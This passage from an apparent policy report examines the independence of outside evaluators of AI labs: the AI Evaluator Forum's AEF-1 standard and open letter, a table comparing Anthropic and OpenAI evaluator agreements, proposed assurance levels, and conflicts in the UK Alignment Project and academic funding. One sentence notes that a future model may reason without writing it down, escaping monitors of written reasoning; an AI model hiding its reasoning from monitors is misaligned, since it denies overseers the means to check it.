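or about 0.06 percentage points. There is roughly a 95 percent chance that the official rate will be between 0.87 and 1.13 percent. A company would therefore know its likely grade in advance, and could fix the model or postpone the official test. Fixing the model is what MLCommons wants companies to do. But the published grades could give too favourable a picture of the industry if companies with poor practice scores stay away, unless MLCommons tests their models without being asked.

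### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

No lab governs the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. On 4 December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the evaluator and the terms it works under, but its conflict-of-interest rules have the gaps that Bak-Coleman found.

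Early adopters of the AEF-1 standard include Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which used it in its pilot with four labs. Following the standard evidently did not rule out the silent exit in that pilot.

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. It set five conditions for embedded evaluators:

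- Labs should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the lab's board. Labs may redact reports only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
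- Labs should not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding should be able to survive one.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the lab's senior risk assessors, including candid private conversations with staff.

The agreements of autumn 2026 meet some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
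|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR largely qualifies; Accenture does not, because it is a major customer | Goodfire is doubtful, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several evaluators | METR, Accenture and SecureBio | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Transparency | METR can publish, subject to narrow redactions; the others have more limited rights | Assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
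| Protection from retaliation | Anthropic does not fund METR but can end its access | OpenAI can decline to renew agreements |
| Employee-equivalent access | Nearly, for METR; less for the others | Only what each assessment needs |

Both companies found it easy to appoint several evaluators, but neither gave up the power to stop inviting them. Giving up that power may be the hardest condition for a lab to accept voluntarily. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared, so it could not have been responding to the rule about other business, but it did not cancel the partnership afterwards.

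A lab could meet the letter's transparency condition and still publish a report whose conclusions outsiders could not check. The letter's exception for intellectual property could have covered much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, because the company said those details would help competitors. Anthropic can also redact legally privileged material, but the letter does not list privilege as a permitted reason.

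The Forum has no power over labs. Its members could enforce the conditions by refusing worse terms, but they have not done so. Transluce's chief executive and a METR policy researcher signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later both organisations accepted narrower access at OpenAI. They may well have been right to accept, since even limited access can reveal something useful. But a lab that sees evaluators accept less than they asked for has little reason to offer more next time.

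Evaluators also have an interest in these rules, since the letter calls for more embedded evaluators with better access and more secure funding, all of which would benefit the Forum's members. Evaluators who write their own standard may also be lenient about conflicts that most of them share. Bak-Coleman noted that many of the members belong to the same network of donors and staff connected to effective altruism. Academics from outside this network signed the letter, but signing gives them no continuing role in how the Forum writes or applies its standards.

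### Levels of assurance

AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, but readers also need to know how much confidence to place in the result. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), set up by former OpenAI staff, has worked on this problem. Its executive director, Miles Brundage, and colleagues at 27 other institutions proposed principles for auditing labs, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

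They also proposed four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels relying less on the company's honesty. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, the highest, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

Labels like these would help readers distinguish between the very different reviews that the White House Accord allows. They would also discourage a lab from presenting a limited test as proof that its whole operation is safe. But someone would still have to assign the level, and both an auditor grading its own work and a lab paying for the audit would be tempted to choose a high one.

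### The Alignment Project

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of the labs AISI tests contribute to the fund. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its 16 backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and several philanthropic and investment funds.

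The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, read the short first versions and helped 101 shortlisted applicants develop full proposals. The sponsors could easily have become attached to proposals they had helped write. A separate panel therefore assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions, as described in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Sixty projects received grants.

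HEI separates the people who commission a study from those who review the finished report. The Alignment Project applies its separation earlier, by keeping the people who helped prepare projects from influencing which ones are chosen. Its own team then reviews the final report to check whether the researchers delivered what they had agreed to, which is more contract management than scientific review. Journals will review many of the papers, but a disappointing result that nobody submits to a journal may get no outside scrutiny.

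Funders can take part in the selection, and each may score applications by its own criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A lab could therefore fund well-reviewed projects that suit its own plans and leave equally good projects about its weaknesses to the other funders, without anyone having to reject critics for being critics.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI wrote that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could get money. This is plausible, because full applications were due four months before OpenAI announced the grant. Anthropic and AWS had backed the funding project since its launch, so the timing gives no similar assurance about them.

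The rules on publication are less settled than those on selection. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and advised them to check the funder's requirements before releasing results. Projects with venture capital could face further limits for commercial reasons. This policy doesn't give funders a general veto, but it is a weaker safeguard than HEI's rule that it publishes every study whatever the result. Young academics must also raise the matter themselves with a funder whose agreement is "typically not negotiable".

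Researchers keep ownership of what they invent. The project gets a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, which should make it easier for labs to adopt a useful safety method. AISI normally pays monthly, after researchers have done the work and reported on their milestones. These reports, along with regular calls, let AISI learn about results early. The published guidance does not entitle the other funders to the same regular reports.

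Labs contribute computing as well as money. AWS and Anthropic provided computing resources at the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and the project can offer credits for using commercial models. This support does not include access to a lab's training records or internal agents. OpenAI describes a division of labour in which labs do the research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, while outsiders explore theory and ideas that may not fit any company's plans. In line with this division, the successful projects include economics, mathematics and cognitive science.

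A good argument for this division is that if the labs' present methods stop working, the world will need ideas from people who did not depend on them. But theoretical work seldom embarrasses a particular company, and even a large grant does not let a researcher without internal access check what a company says about its own models. The Alignment Project can therefore complement embedded evaluators but cannot replace them.

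### Advisers with two roles

Some of the project's expert advisers also have ties to labs. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government press release that announced OpenAI's contribution to the fund, listed Kolter's university post but not his seat on the new funder's board.

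UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, while the panel and selection board choose the grants. That separation is also useful because Yoshua Bengio, one of the advisers, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, and LawZero may well have earned its grant. But an adviser who helps set priorities can give some applicants an advantage before anyone scores a proposal. AISI could address this concern by publishing which advisers stepped aside from which discussions.

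AISI has a conflict of interest too, because a lab that disliked one of its evaluations could stop supporting its fund. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* raised the question of independence at the fund's launch. The record since then is fairly reassuring. AISI published unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra seven months after OpenAI's contribution became public. Losing the contributions would also not close AISI's testing teams, because the money pays for outside research.

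The fund's future is less certain than its independence. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. AISI later closed applications, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. HEI, by contrast, plans its research five years at a time. Academics who cannot count on another round may be reluctant to hire staff or train students for a subject that needs more than one round of funding.

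### Universities, credits and faculty funding

Labs also support academics directly, often with credits for their own services. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had recently released two models with downloadable weights, offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests subjects such as making models safer to release openly, but invites other ideas too.

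Credits tie a researcher to a supplier more closely than cash does, and they probably cost the company less than their face value. The tie is fairly loose with downloadable models, because a researcher can keep a copy, examine its internals, and repeat the experiment on other computers if the credits stop. None of this is possible with a closed model, which the company may change or retire before anyone else has checked the result.

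Publication terms matter as much as the size of the gift. The AI Safety Fund favoured open release, whereas the Alignment Project left restrictions to individual agreements. Many research universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor suppress findings, although they may accept a short delay to protect patents or confidential data. Their academics have the university's support when a company objects to a paper. This protection is weaker for academics who also work for the company, because an employment contract may impose confidentiality that a research grant would not.

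Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which first appeared in 2020. They examined AI faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding they could establish, 48 (58 percent) had received money from a large technology company. The count covered whole careers, so an old student fellowship counted the same as a current grant, and four leading departments may not be representative of the rest. The study shows that such funding was common, but not whether it changed anyone's conclusions.

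More recent grant lists show similar ties among the organisations that now evaluate labs. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty all received money from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and Anthropic had helped finance, in the round announced in December 2025. Within a year, Apollo was assessing OpenAI from the inside, while SecureBio and Faculty (by then part of Accenture) were evaluating Anthropic. These grants are a weaker tie than a direct fee, because the money was pooled with philanthropic donations and supported specific research projects, but a reader who looked only at each evaluator's current contract would miss them.

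### The case for company ties

People who know a lab from the inside can save outside researchers a lot of wasted effort. An academic might spend two years improving a way to monitor a model's written reasoning, when a colleague at a lab already knows that its next model will do most of its reasoning without writing it down. Company staff can also tell a benchmark's designers that it no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, or explain why a proposed safeguard would be too slow to use.

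Keeping sponsors at a distance made it harder for HEI to produce relevant work in its early years. The AI Safety Fund could have a worse version of this problem, because a year-long study of a deployed model may finish after the lab has replaced the model.

Researchers benefit most from company knowledge when choosing questions and designing tests, but company interests are most dangerous when the results are being judged. An AI consortium could treat lab staff much as HEI treats its sponsors, by asking them what problems they face, recording their suggestions publicly, and excluding them from decisions about grants, grades and publication. Lab staff could still steer researchers away from an awkward subject by never mentioning it, so the consortium would also need to take research questions from people with no connection to a lab.
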